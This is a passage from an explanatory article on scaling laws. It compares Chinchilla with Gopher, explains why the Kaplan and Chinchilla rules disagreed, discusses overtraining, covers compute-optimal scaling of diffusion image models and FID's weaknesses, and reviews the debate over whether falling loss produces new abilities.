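| Limited model size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's limited training data added almost five times as much to its loss as its limited size did. Making the model a quarter as large raised the loss by 0.03, while training it on more text lowered the loss by 0.09.

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test DeepMind ran:

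| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam-style questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions, with five examples) | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| WikiText-103 (perplexity, lower is better) | 7.75 | 7.16 |

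Chinchilla scored higher than Gopher in 51 MMLU subjects and lower in four. GPT-3, with two and a half times Chinchilla's parameters, had scored 43.9 percent overall. Chinchilla also beat MT-NLG on most of the tests used to evaluate both models, although MT-NLG was more than seven times its size. Because the compute needed to run a model depends on its size, running Chinchilla took about a quarter as much compute as running Gopher.

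The comparison wasn't perfectly clean, because DeepMind also changed the training algorithm, which improved results in its own tests, and made small changes to the tokenizer and the mix of text. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that Chinchilla, with four times as much training data, may have seen more of the language-modeling test text, so they put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench. They had only two comparable runs at this scale. Every run in the analysis used less than one full pass through the data, so the 20-to-1 rule doesn't cover training repeatedly on a limited dataset. Still, a gain of more than 7 points on MMLU from a model a quarter of the size is strong evidence that the large models of 2020 to 2022 had too many parameters for their data.

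### Why the two rules disagreed

The learning-rate explanation was mostly wrong. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the disagreement to how the two teams counted parameters. OpenAI's team left out the embedding parameters, while DeepMind's team included them. The choice hardly matters in a large model, but embeddings make up about half the total in a model with 10 million non-embedding parameters.

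Leaving out embedding parameters makes small models appear to grow faster than they do. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with 1 million non-embedding parameters has 5.7 million in total, and one with 100 million has 122 million. A 100-fold increase in non-embedding parameters is therefore only a 21-fold increase in total parameters. An exponent fitted to the non-embedding count will be too high, and most of OpenAI's models were small enough for this to matter.

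Pearce and Song checked this by using DeepMind's formula to generate artificial results for models of the sizes OpenAI had used. When they counted parameters as OpenAI had, the exponent for model size came out between 0.74 and 0.78, close to OpenAI's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

Porian and colleagues took a more direct route. They reproduced OpenAI's method with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then corrected one thing at a time, over more than 900 runs in all. These are their results on one of two collections of web text:

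| Setup | Exponent for model size | Range of optimal tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's method | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Batch size and other settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

(The first row corresponds to an exponent of 0.88 in OpenAI's experiments. The better-known 0.73 includes a correction for batch size.)

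The last layer turns the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated the compute by about 10 percent for the larger models and 90 percent for the smallest. Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises from near zero. OpenAI's warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model, longer than the best total training length for some of the small ones. Those small models needed extra tokens to finish warmup, which inflated the optimal amount of data at low compute and made that amount seem to grow slowly as compute increased.

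Matching the learning-rate decay to each run moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, although DeepMind's team had thought this correction essential. The final setup had no decay and still agreed with Chinchilla. Most of the errors in OpenAI's rule were thus largest in small models and shrank with size. Such errors are dangerous in any scaling study because they change the slope of the line that researchers extrapolate.

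### The error in the published formula

DeepMind's paper had a problem of its own. Its third method implied a ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which conflicted with the other two methods and with the ratio DeepMind had used. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colors of dots in one of the paper's graphs and fitted the formula again:

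L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

This version gives about 20 tokens per parameter and an exponent for model size of 0.51 (standard error 0.02), and the three methods now agree.

Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. DeepMind's team had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best values, because it averaged the errors over data points instead of adding them up. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this. The same fault explains the paper's narrow confidence interval for the exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required about 600,000 training runs to justify.

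The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, which halves the predicted gap from about 0.06 to 0.03. Even so, it implies that a model with the right balance of size and data could have matched Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's training compute. The 20-to-1 rule still holds after the correction, but forecasters who used the published constants had the wrong irreducible loss and misjudged how much additional data lowers loss.

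### Training past the optimum

The 20-to-1 rule minimizes loss for a given amount of training compute and ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. Training takes about 6N operations per token and running the model takes about 2N, so a developer that expects heavy use should minimize

6N × (training tokens) + 2N × (tokens processed in use)

for whatever loss it wants to reach. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted that a smaller model than the optimum made sense when running costs mattered.

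Suppose a developer trains a model of 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens. By the corrected formula, a model of 7 billion parameters would reach the same loss with about 580 billion tokens. The smaller model would take 19 percent more compute to train, but if users then put 2 trillion tokens through it, it would need 28 percent less compute over its lifetime. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) gives the same example with a saving of 17 percent, because it uses DeepMind's original constants.

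Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, moved steadily in this direction. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists the figures for the smaller Llama models, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists those for the largest Llama 3 and for Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
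| Llama 1 | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Llama 3 (small) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| Llama 3 (largest) | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 37 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 250 |

High ratios of training tokens to parameters are now normal. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) includes a survey of 257 models whose developers disclosed both numbers. The median ratio was 6,800 for models below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. For mixture-of-experts models, the median was 1,640 tokens per active parameter. Developers of many leading models disclose neither number, so the survey probably represents open models better than frontier ones. According to *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026), developers still often train the largest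 models in a family near the compute-optimal ratio, as Meta did with Llama 3.

Overtraining works because loss keeps falling far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters and found that loss and average scores on a broad set of tests both kept improving. They trained the smallest on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and the others on at most 1,000.

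Overtraining also makes training compute a less reliable measure of capability. By the 6ND rule, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, more than Chinchilla. Meta could have reached a lower loss with the same training compute by training a larger model on fewer tokens, but that model would have taken more compute to run. Two models with equal training compute can therefore differ in loss even if their developers used identical methods and data.

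### How fragile are these fits?

Later studies mostly agree that parameters and data should grow together, but they disagree about the ratio. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fitted a different formula to DeepMind's own data. The exponents were 0.51 for parameters and 0.49 for tokens, which means almost exactly equal growth, but the best ratio was about 36 tokens per parameter. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found a best ratio of only about 4.6 in experiments of 10¹⁸ to 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and attributes the difference to its data, architecture and training algorithm. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in which better data lowered the best ratio. DeepMind's figure of 20 tokens per parameter is best understood as a measurement of its setup in 2022, and the ratio for image models has to be measured separately.

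Within that setup, the ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is fairly robust. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper differ by up to 15.2 percent from those implied by the models' listed dimensions. They repeated the analysis with three versions of the counts, and the ratio stayed near 20 each time. They also tested the effect of deliberate errors. Random noise mostly widened the uncertainty, and multiplying every count by the same factor changed the ratio but kept it constant as compute grew. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model made the best ratio change with compute. This kind of error distorts the counts of small models most, much as OpenAI's way of counting embeddings did.

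Scaling laws also depend on how thoroughly researchers tune their small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models of up to 268 million. They found no reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each scale. With 64 combinations a law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were harder to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Tuning too little therefore makes small models look worse than they are and exaggerates the benefit of size.

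Lourie and colleagues also found that the way of counting parameters made little difference to how well the resulting law predicted loss. This does not necessarily contradict Pearce and Song, who measured something different, because a law that predicts loss well can still be wrong about the best split between model size and data.

The fitted formula also depends on the range of token-to-parameter ratios in the experiments. When Sardana and colleagues fitted DeepMind's formula only to their runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, the irreducible loss was 0.17. Including all their runs raised it to 1.45. The narrower fit overestimated how much a model gains from very long training, and even the full fit described their smallest model poorly. An irreducible loss estimated this way is weak evidence of how close language models are to a limit.

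The second of DeepMind's methods, which has become one of the most widely used, can be wrong even with perfect data. Czech and colleagues applied it to noise-free results generated from a known formula, and it gave the wrong optimum unless α and β were equal. This is because the method fits a symmetrical parabola to a lopsided valley in the loss. The parabola's lowest point is off by the same factor at every compute budget, so the method recommends the wrong sizes even though it gets the exponents right. With DeepMind's constants the error was at most about 4 percent, but it can be much larger when the experiments aren't centered on the optimum. In Meta's data for Llama 3, where this was the main problem, the method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60 percent.

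That mistake would have wasted only 6.5 percent of the training compute, or about $1.4 million, because loss changes little near the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. This makes the optimum hard to locate, but a rough ratio is usually good enough for predicting the loss of a large run. It is less adequate for predicting how much text the run will need. For a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the scale of Grok 4, a ratio of 4.6 implies 20 trillion tokens and a ratio of 36 implies 55 trillion.

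## Do diffusion image models improve with scale in the same way?

Diffusion image models improve predictably with scale, and their loss follows the same kinds of equation as that of language models. But researchers established this only from 2024 onwards. The big gains in image quality in 2021 and 2022 came with new methods, some of which improved the images without extra parameters or training. Later experiments suggest that image models need more tokens per parameter than language models, and that the best ratio depends on how researchers measure quality.

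### What improved the images of 2021 and 2022

Switching from ADM's method to that of latent diffusion, which works on compressed images, cut the computation per pass through the network by about 90 percent without worsening FID. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) reports 1,120 billion operations per pass for ADM and 104 billion for latent diffusion, with FIDs of 10.94 and 10.56. These figures are for versions that generate pictures of a requested category from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

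Human raters preferred GLIDE's images to those of OpenAI's earlier DALL-E, although GLIDE's main network had 3.5 billion parameters and DALL-E had 12 billion, so parameter count can't explain GLIDE's success either. Parameter counts are also a poor guide to how much computation each system used, because GLIDE uses diffusion while DALL-E generates an image token by token.

Google researchers found in 2022 that enlarging the text encoder of their image model, Imagen, improved its images more than enlarging its denoising network did. The encoder is a language model, already trained on text alone, that turns the caption into numbers for the denoising network. An image model's parameter count and training compute usually leave out the language model, so they don't capture this kind of scaling.

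### Guidance

Classifier-free guidance had a larger effect on measured quality than most changes in size. During training, the program hides the caption or category from a small share of the examples, often a tenth, so that one network learns to estimate the noise both with and without it. At each step of generation, the program combines the two estimates:

ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + s · [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

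Here x is the noisy image, c is the caption or category, ∅ is a blank one, and s is the guidance strength. Setting s = 1 gives the ordinary estimate, and a larger s exaggerates the caption's effect on it.

Peebles and Xie report the effect on ImageNet for three models, including their own, DiT. Another, ADM, used an older form of guidance, in which a separate image classifier steers the generation. Recall measures how much of the variety in real images the generated images cover.

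| Model | FID without guidance | FID with guidance | Recall without | Recall with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 10.94 | 4.59 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Latent diffusion | 10.56 | 3.60 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| DiT | 9.62 | 2.27 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Guidance cut DiT's FID by 76 percent without any further training. Tripling training from 2.35 million steps to 7 million lowered the guided FID by 11 percent, from 2.55 to 2.27. However, guidance reduces the variety of the images and needs two noise estimates per step instead of one.

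This can make comparisons between models misleading. If researchers use guidance on a new model but not on the old one, they can mistake its effect for an effect of size. Using the same strength for both doesn't fully solve the problem, because the best strength differs between models. In *ABRA*, a scaling study from the company Luma AI, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the best strength falls as models grow and as they train for longer. They note that Mei and colleagues had already reported the trend with model size in 2024. For a fair comparison, researchers have to switch guidance off, as Peebles and Xie did in their scaling experiments, or find the best strength for each model separately.

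### The weaknesses of FID

To calculate FID, a program passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through an image-recognition network and records the network's internal features. It summarizes each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features, then computes

FID = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is zero when the means and covariances match.

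FID therefore describes a whole collection of images and doesn't depend on whether any image matches its caption. Researchers often measure that match with CLIPScore, which uses CLIP, a network trained on captioned images. The two measures can lead to very different conclusions. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) compared 61 ways of setting up diffusion training. Two of them had almost equal CLIP scores on ImageNet, 0.256 and 0.253, but FIDs of 80 and 44.

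The score also depends on how it is computed. Peebles and Xie warn that small differences in implementation change it, so they ran all their images through ADM's evaluation code. Esser and colleagues computed FID from CLIP's features rather than from those of Inception, the usual recognition network, so their scores can't be compared with ADM's.

Training loss avoids some of these problems. *Chimera* (Ge, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Adobe, argues for using it because it doesn't depend on guidance or on the procedure for generating images. But losses are comparable only between models with the same training objective and mix of noise levels, and a low loss doesn't guarantee attractive pictures. Most scaling experiments on diffusion models report both loss and some measure of the generated images.

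### Larger networks with the method held fixed

Peebles and Xie ran the first of these experiments to denoise with a transformer instead of the convolutional network used in earlier diffusion models. Their diffusion transformer (DiT) cuts a compressed image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. They trained a model for 400,000 steps at each of the 12 combinations of four network sizes and three patch sizes. Halving the width of the patches quadruples the number of tokens, and so at least quadruples the computation, but barely changes the number of parameters.

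FID improved with larger networks and with smaller patches. Models with similar computation per image had similar FIDs even when their parameter counts differed, so computation predicted quality better than parameter count did. Small models trained for longer eventually used compute less efficiently than large models trained for fewer steps.

Peebles and Xie also tested whether a small model could make up for its size by taking more denoising steps. Their second-largest network, using 1,000 steps and 80.7 trillion operations per image, reached an FID of 25.9, still worse than the 23.7 that the largest network reached with 128 steps and 15.2 trillion operations.

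The network's design also mattered in these experiments. The researchers tried four ways of feeding the category and noise level into the largest network. After 400,000 training steps, the best had nearly half the FID of the simplest, using almost exactly the same amount of compute.

Esser and colleagues scaled a related design to 8 billion parameters. It uses rectified flow, which mixes the image x₀ and the noise ε along a straight line, x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, and trains the network to estimate ε − x₀. They trained models of several sizes for 500,000 steps of 4,096 images each. Loss on held-out images fell smoothly with size and training time, with no sign of leveling off. Lower loss correlated strongly with human preference and with higher scores on GenEval, a test that uses object detectors to check whether an image contains the requested objects, numbers, colors and positions.

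Their GenEval results allow a rough comparison between size and other improvements:

| Change | GenEval before | GenEval after |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing half the training captions with machine-written ones (small model) | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Enlarging the model from about 0.8 to 8 billion parameters | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Post-training the largest model on preferences between images | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Raising that model's resolution from 512 to 1,024 pixels | 0.71 | 0.74 |

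The 0.8 billion figure is an estimate from the model's depth. Increasing the parameter count roughly tenfold raised the score by 10 points, and better captions raised it by nearly 7 points with no change in model size. The two gains started from different scores, so they don't show what share of the final score each change contributed. They do show that scale still helped after the researchers had settled on a method, and that other changes helped too.

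Li, Lal and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers for Text-to-Image Generation*. They trained transformers of 0.3 to 8 billion parameters on up to 600 million images and found that a design using only self-attention scaled better than designs that add the caption through a separate attention step. In a controlled comparison, a 2.3-billion-parameter model of this type outperformed the convolutional network from SDXL. Neither this study nor Mei and colleagues' work on latent diffusion models determined how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data.

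### The first compute-optimal law

Diffusion image models had no compute-optimal scaling law when DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion made them famous in 2022. *Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers* (Liang, He and colleagues, October 2024) presented the first one for text-to-image models, more than four years after Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws for language models.

To measure how much scale contributed to the early gains in image models, researchers need to know how much a given increase in compute improves a model when the method stays the same. OpenAI had a curve showing this for language models before it built GPT-3. Nobody had one for the image models of 2021 and 2022, so nobody could separate the effect of scale from the effects of guidance, image compression and better text encoders. Scale very probably helped, because it has helped in every controlled experiment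 since then. But no measurement shows that it was the main cause, and the large gains from guidance and compression are evidence against that.

Liang and colleagues used the isoFLOP method from the Chinchilla paper, with six compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Their training set was 108 million captioned images, and most runs used each image at most once. The fits gave

N = 0.0009 · C^0.568 and D = 187 · C^0.432

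for the best numbers of parameters and tokens. At the best split, loss was proportional to C^−0.027 and FID to C^−0.234. Ten times the compute therefore lowered the loss by 6 percent but FID by 42 percent.

The law was tested on one larger model, with 958 million parameters, trained with 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, 250 times the largest compute budget in the fit. Over that range the equations predict a fall in loss from 0.74 to 0.63 and a fall in FID from about 91 to 25. The model came close to both predictions. This is good evidence that diffusion models are as predictable as language models, at least with one method and one kind of data.

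### ABRA

ABRA extended the evidence to larger models and more training compute. Chickering and colleagues trained six transformers with between 60 million and 2 billion parameters, using about 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP. The largest run used only about a thirtieth of GPT-3's training compute. The parameter counts exclude the text encoder, a 4-billion-parameter language model twice the size of the largest image network.

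The researchers tuned the learning rate on small models and used a rule called μP, which adjusts training settings as the network grows, to carry it over to the larger ones. Because they never lowered the learning rate during a run, a single run gave a usable loss at every length of training. They estimated the best split in four steps:

1. They trained each model on up to 400 image tokens per parameter and measured its loss at intervals on 100,000 images.
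2. They joined the measurements for each model into a smooth curve.
3. At each ratio of tokens to parameters, they fitted a power law relating loss to compute across the different model sizes.
4. They compared these power laws at fixed compute and took the ratio with the lowest loss.

The loss in a single training step was too noisy to track improvement. In the 250-million-parameter model, random variation between batches was four to seven times as large as the improvement over 10,000 steps. The team therefore kept a second copy of each model, set to a running average of its parameters during training, and measured the loss of that copy.

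The best ratio was about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the Chinchilla rule for language, and it stayed nearly constant as compute grew. The 68 percent interval is 180 to 270, accounting only for measurement noise. The estimate excludes the 60-million-parameter model, which didn't fit the trend, but including it only lowers the ratio to 186. Leaving out any one of the other models gives a ratio between 188 and 207.

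The tenfold difference is between unlike units. A token in ABRA is a square of 16 by 16 pixels, and there is no reason to expect it to carry as much information as a fragment of a word. The best ratio also depends on resolution. In a smaller experiment with models of up to 500 million parameters, it rose from 165 tokens per parameter for images 256 pixels across to 247 for images 768 pixels across. Because larger images contain more tokens, a model with 1 billion parameters would still need fewer of them at those ratios, about 107 million compared with 645 million of the small ones.

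The same experiment gave a ratio of 235 at 512 pixels, the resolution of the main study. The gap between 235 and 200 reasonably indicates how uncertain the figure is. Repeated training data adds to the uncertainty. The training set had only about 100 million images, and at the estimated optimum the largest model had gone through it almost four times, while the smallest had gone through it less than once.

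By this standard, the largest model in Stable Diffusion 3's scaling study may have been trained on too little data. Before later training at higher resolution, it trained for 500,000 steps at 256 pixels, or about 520 billion image tokens, which is 65 per parameter. But the model has separate parameters for text and images. Counting only those that process images roughly doubles the ratio to 130, not far below ABRA's 165 for that resolution.

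Chickering and colleagues describe overtraining a diffusion model as nearly harmless. With compute held fixed, doubling the ratio from its optimum raised the loss by less than 0.5 percent. But even a small increase matters because their fitted loss curve is very flat, with an exponent of 0.014, so using ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only about 3 percent. Offsetting a 0.5 percent increase would take over 40 percent more compute, and offsetting a 0.2 percent increase would take 15 percent more.

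They also argue that language models tolerate overtraining much less well, and report a penalty of about 4 percent in one set of open models. But under the corrected Chinchilla formula, doubling the tokens per parameter at fixed compute raises the loss of a language model with about 1 billion parameters by only about 0.2 percent. The larger penalties may therefore come from how those particular models were trained. The advice for image models is better supported. Their loss rose steeply when they had too little data, so a developer unsure of the optimum should choose a smaller model and more data.

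### Why the two laws disagree

ABRA finds that model size should grow more slowly with compute than Liang and colleagues found. Its exponent for model size is 0.495, compared with their 0.568. With a thousand times the compute, a model should be 31 times as large under ABRA's law and 51 times as large under Liang and colleagues'.

The two laws agree quite well at around 1 billion parameters. Liang and colleagues' law gives about 270 tokens per parameter at the budget of their test run. They counted 256 image tokens, 120 text tokens and one token for the noise level in each example, so this is about 185 image tokens per parameter. ABRA's figure for the same resolution is 165. The laws differ in how the best ratio changes with compute. Under Liang and colleagues' law, it falls by 27 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, so very large models that followed their law would be undertrained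 if ABRA is right.

Liang and colleagues' successful prediction doesn't establish the best balance between model size and training data. They trained only one model at the larger budget, and loss changes little near the optimum, so a somewhat smaller model trained on more data might have reached the same loss or a lower one.

Two features of Liang and colleagues' experiments could have made the exponent too high. By their own formula, the best models at their six budgets had only about 4 to 42 million parameters, all smaller than the 60-million-parameter model that Chickering and colleagues excluded as an outlier. Liang and colleagues also used one learning rate, 10⁻⁴, for every size, but Ge and colleagues showed that under standard training rules the best learning rate shifts as a diffusion transformer grows. A rate that suited large models better than small ones would exaggerate how much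 size helps, as poorly chosen settings did in early scaling laws for language models.

Noise is another possible cause. Liang and colleagues fitted their law to a smoothed version of the training loss. When Chickering and colleagues fitted ABRA's raw training loss, the exponent for model size ranged from 0.40 to 0.56, depending on whether they included the smallest model and how they constrained the fit.

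Ge and colleagues' results support the tuning explanation. Their image experiments ran from 9 × 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which covers the whole range that Liang and colleagues used, but Ge and colleagues adjusted the training settings for each part of the network as it grew. All three Chinchilla methods gave exponents for model size between 0.48 and 0.52. In a separate test, their adjustment rule cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by 58 percent, so poor settings can easily matter more than differences in size. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also treats the choice of training settings as part of the scaling problem.

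The question isn't settled, because nobody has repeated Liang and colleagues' experiments while correcting one thing at a time, as Porian and colleagues did for language. The architectures also differ, and when Liang and colleagues switched to a network that brings in the caption through a separate attention step, their exponent fell from 0.56 to 0.54. But two later studies with very different designs both found nearly equal growth, so that is the better guess for large image models.

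The ratio itself is less certain. Ge and colleagues fitted the loss on images 256 pixels across with

L = 0.126 + 5.28 / N^0.315 + 33.8 / D^0.336

where N counts only the active parameters, since theirs is a mixture-of-experts model. For a model with 1 billion active parameters, this formula puts the optimum at about 80 tokens per parameter. That is four times the Chinchilla ratio but only half of ABRA's figure for the same resolution. The mixture-of-experts design may account for some of the gap, because the model has many more parameters in total than it uses for any one token.

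For video, Ge and colleagues found exponents for model size of 0.54 to 0.56, and they suggest that learning motion as well as appearance puts more demands on the network. The evidence that video really differs from images is weak, because one of their three methods gave an 80 percent interval of 0.47 to 0.80, which includes 0.5, the value at which model size and data grow equally.

### The best split depends on the measure

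All of these ratios minimize loss. Chickering and colleagues repeated their analysis with common measures of image quality, using the best guidance strength for each model and measure. Each measure improved predictably with compute, but each had a different optimum:

| Measure | What it assesses | Best image tokens per parameter | Change in best ratio with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
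| Loss | error in the denoising estimate | about 200 | about 0 |
| FID | similarity to real images, using Inception | 182 | +32% |
| KID | the same, with a different formula | 257 | +32% |
| CLIPScore | match to the caption, using CLIP | 153 | −11% |
| CMMD | similarity to real images, using CLIP | 294 | −28% |
| KDD | similarity to real images, using DINOv2 | 121 | −13% |

A developer aiming for the best FID would put most of any extra compute into data, with model size growing as C^0.44. One aiming for the best CLIPScore would put slightly more into the model, with an exponent of 0.53. As compute grows, the best ratio of data to model size rises for both measures that use the Inception recognition network and falls for those that use CLIP or DINOv2. Some of the apparent differences in how image models scale may therefore come from the networks used to measure them. Chickering and colleagues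 did not test which measure best predicts human preferences at these scales.

They tested how well the models' internal features work for recognizing objects in ImageNet photographs. The best ratio for recognition was well below 200 but rose with compute. They estimate that it will match the best ratio for generating images at about 5 × 10²² FLOP, about five times the compute of their largest run, in a model of 6 billion parameters.

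## When does lower loss become a new ability?

Loss measures a language model's average error in predicting the next token. A fall from 2.0 to 1.9 doesn't directly show whether the model can now answer questions, write working programs or produce readable prose that it couldn't before. Forecasting abilities from scale therefore requires predicting loss from compute, then predicting abilities from loss. The first step works well, but researchers have argued about the second since 2020.

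If a model's losses on the tokens of the correct answer to a question add up to ℓ, the model gives that answer with probability e^(−ℓ). But the pretraining loss is an average over every token in a huge body of text. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to an addition problem, and that a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5, where it is right 0.7 percent of the time, to zero. The model would have learned to add, but this would lower its average loss by only 0.000005.

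### The scaling hypothesis

The belief that better prediction leads to general ability grew out of an older argument about research strategy. *The Bitter Lesson* (Rich Sutton, 2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 used massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton argues that because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, built-in knowledge helps at first but later holds a system back. The essay doesn't estimate how much ability a given amount of computation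 produces.

The writer Gwern Branwen applied this reasoning to GPT-3 in 2020. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern argued that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can simply train larger networks on more varied data. Increasingly sophisticated behavior will then appear, because it is the easiest way to predict the data. The argument follows what a model must learn as its error falls, measured in bits per character (one bit is 0.69 in the units of loss used so far):

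1. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter occurs brings this down to about 5.
2. Learning spelling, punctuation and plurals brings it to 3 or 4.
3. Learning which words tend to appear together brings it below 3, and at about 2 the sentences start to make sense.
4. From then on, the errors concern matters such as which pronoun fits a name, whether a character is still alive, or whether an argument leads anywhere.

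These late errors add very little to the loss. One of Gwern's examples is a 72-character sentence about Janelle eating ice cream. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random there loses 1 bit, or 0.014 bits per character, though any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Gwern concluded that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that the final small reductions in loss require most of what people call intelligence.

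Gwern also suggested how the change might happen inside a network. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take, so early in training it memorizes them. But it can't memorize all the arithmetic on the internet, and with enough data and training the general method becomes the more efficient way to predict. The network may then switch abruptly from memorizing to using the general method.

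A model can probably match people at predicting text while reasoning much worse, because it makes up the difference with a better memory for facts, names and phrases. Gwern put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, and asked how anyone could deny understanding to a model that matched it. GPT-3's loss was only about 0.6 bits per character on text like its training data, yet it got most two-digit multiplications wrong. The 0.6 figure comes from its loss of 1.73 nats, or 2.5 bits, per token, and from Brown and colleagues' estimate that a token is about 0.7 words, or roughly four characters. The comparison with people is rough because the human estimates come from different texts.

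The essay also overstates how far loss had fallen. Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats. GPT-2's loss was 2.3 nats, so the fall was about a quarter. If anything, this helps the hypothesis, since GPT-3's new abilities came with a smaller improvement in prediction than Gwern thought.

### The case against it

Critics rarely deny that a perfect predictor of text would have to reason, but they doubt that any feasible reduction in loss will produce that ability. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that loss will keep falling with scale but argues that the abilities people most want might appear only with the last tiny reduction in loss. The scaling laws are relevant if reaching those abilities takes ten times the compute, but not if it takes 10¹⁰⁰ times. Enthusiasts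 replied that GPT-3 was clearly smarter than GPT-2, so a feasible increase in scale had already worked once.

Gwern had listed similar doubts. A model might need more text than exists, or a different architecture, to learn to reason, or it might just keep absorbing facts and surface patterns indefinitely. Gwern also admitted not knowing of anyone who had predicted, in numbers, that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did.

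The psychologist Gary Marcus declared in 2022 that language models would hit a wall (*Gary Marcus vindicated on the limits of scaling?*, 2024). His central objection was that scaling laws are observed regularities in prediction error, which might stop holding and never measured comprehension. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that generating text one token at a time is unreliable by design. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)^n. At e = 1 percent, that is 37 percent for 100 tokens and almost zero for 1,000. The calculation assumes that a model can't notice and correct its mistakes. By the same calculation, if scale reduced e to 0.1 percent, the 100-token answer would stay on course 90 percent of the time.

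The critics had good evidence from early models. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that accuracy in arithmetic was highly correlated with how often the numbers occurred in training text. A model with a general method of addition should add rare numbers as accurately as common ones. Small changes in the wording of a math problem also affected the answers, even when the solution stayed the same, and irrelevant details made GPT-3 do worse.

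### GPT-3 at eight sizes

OpenAI's GPT-3 experiments were the first large test of how abilities change with scale. Brown and colleagues tested the eight models mostly by few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains several solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new problem. The model's parameters don't change, so it has to pick up the task from the prompt. These are some of the few-shot scores, in percent:

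| Parameters | TriviaQA (factual questions) | HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Removing symbols inserted in a word | Reversing a word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
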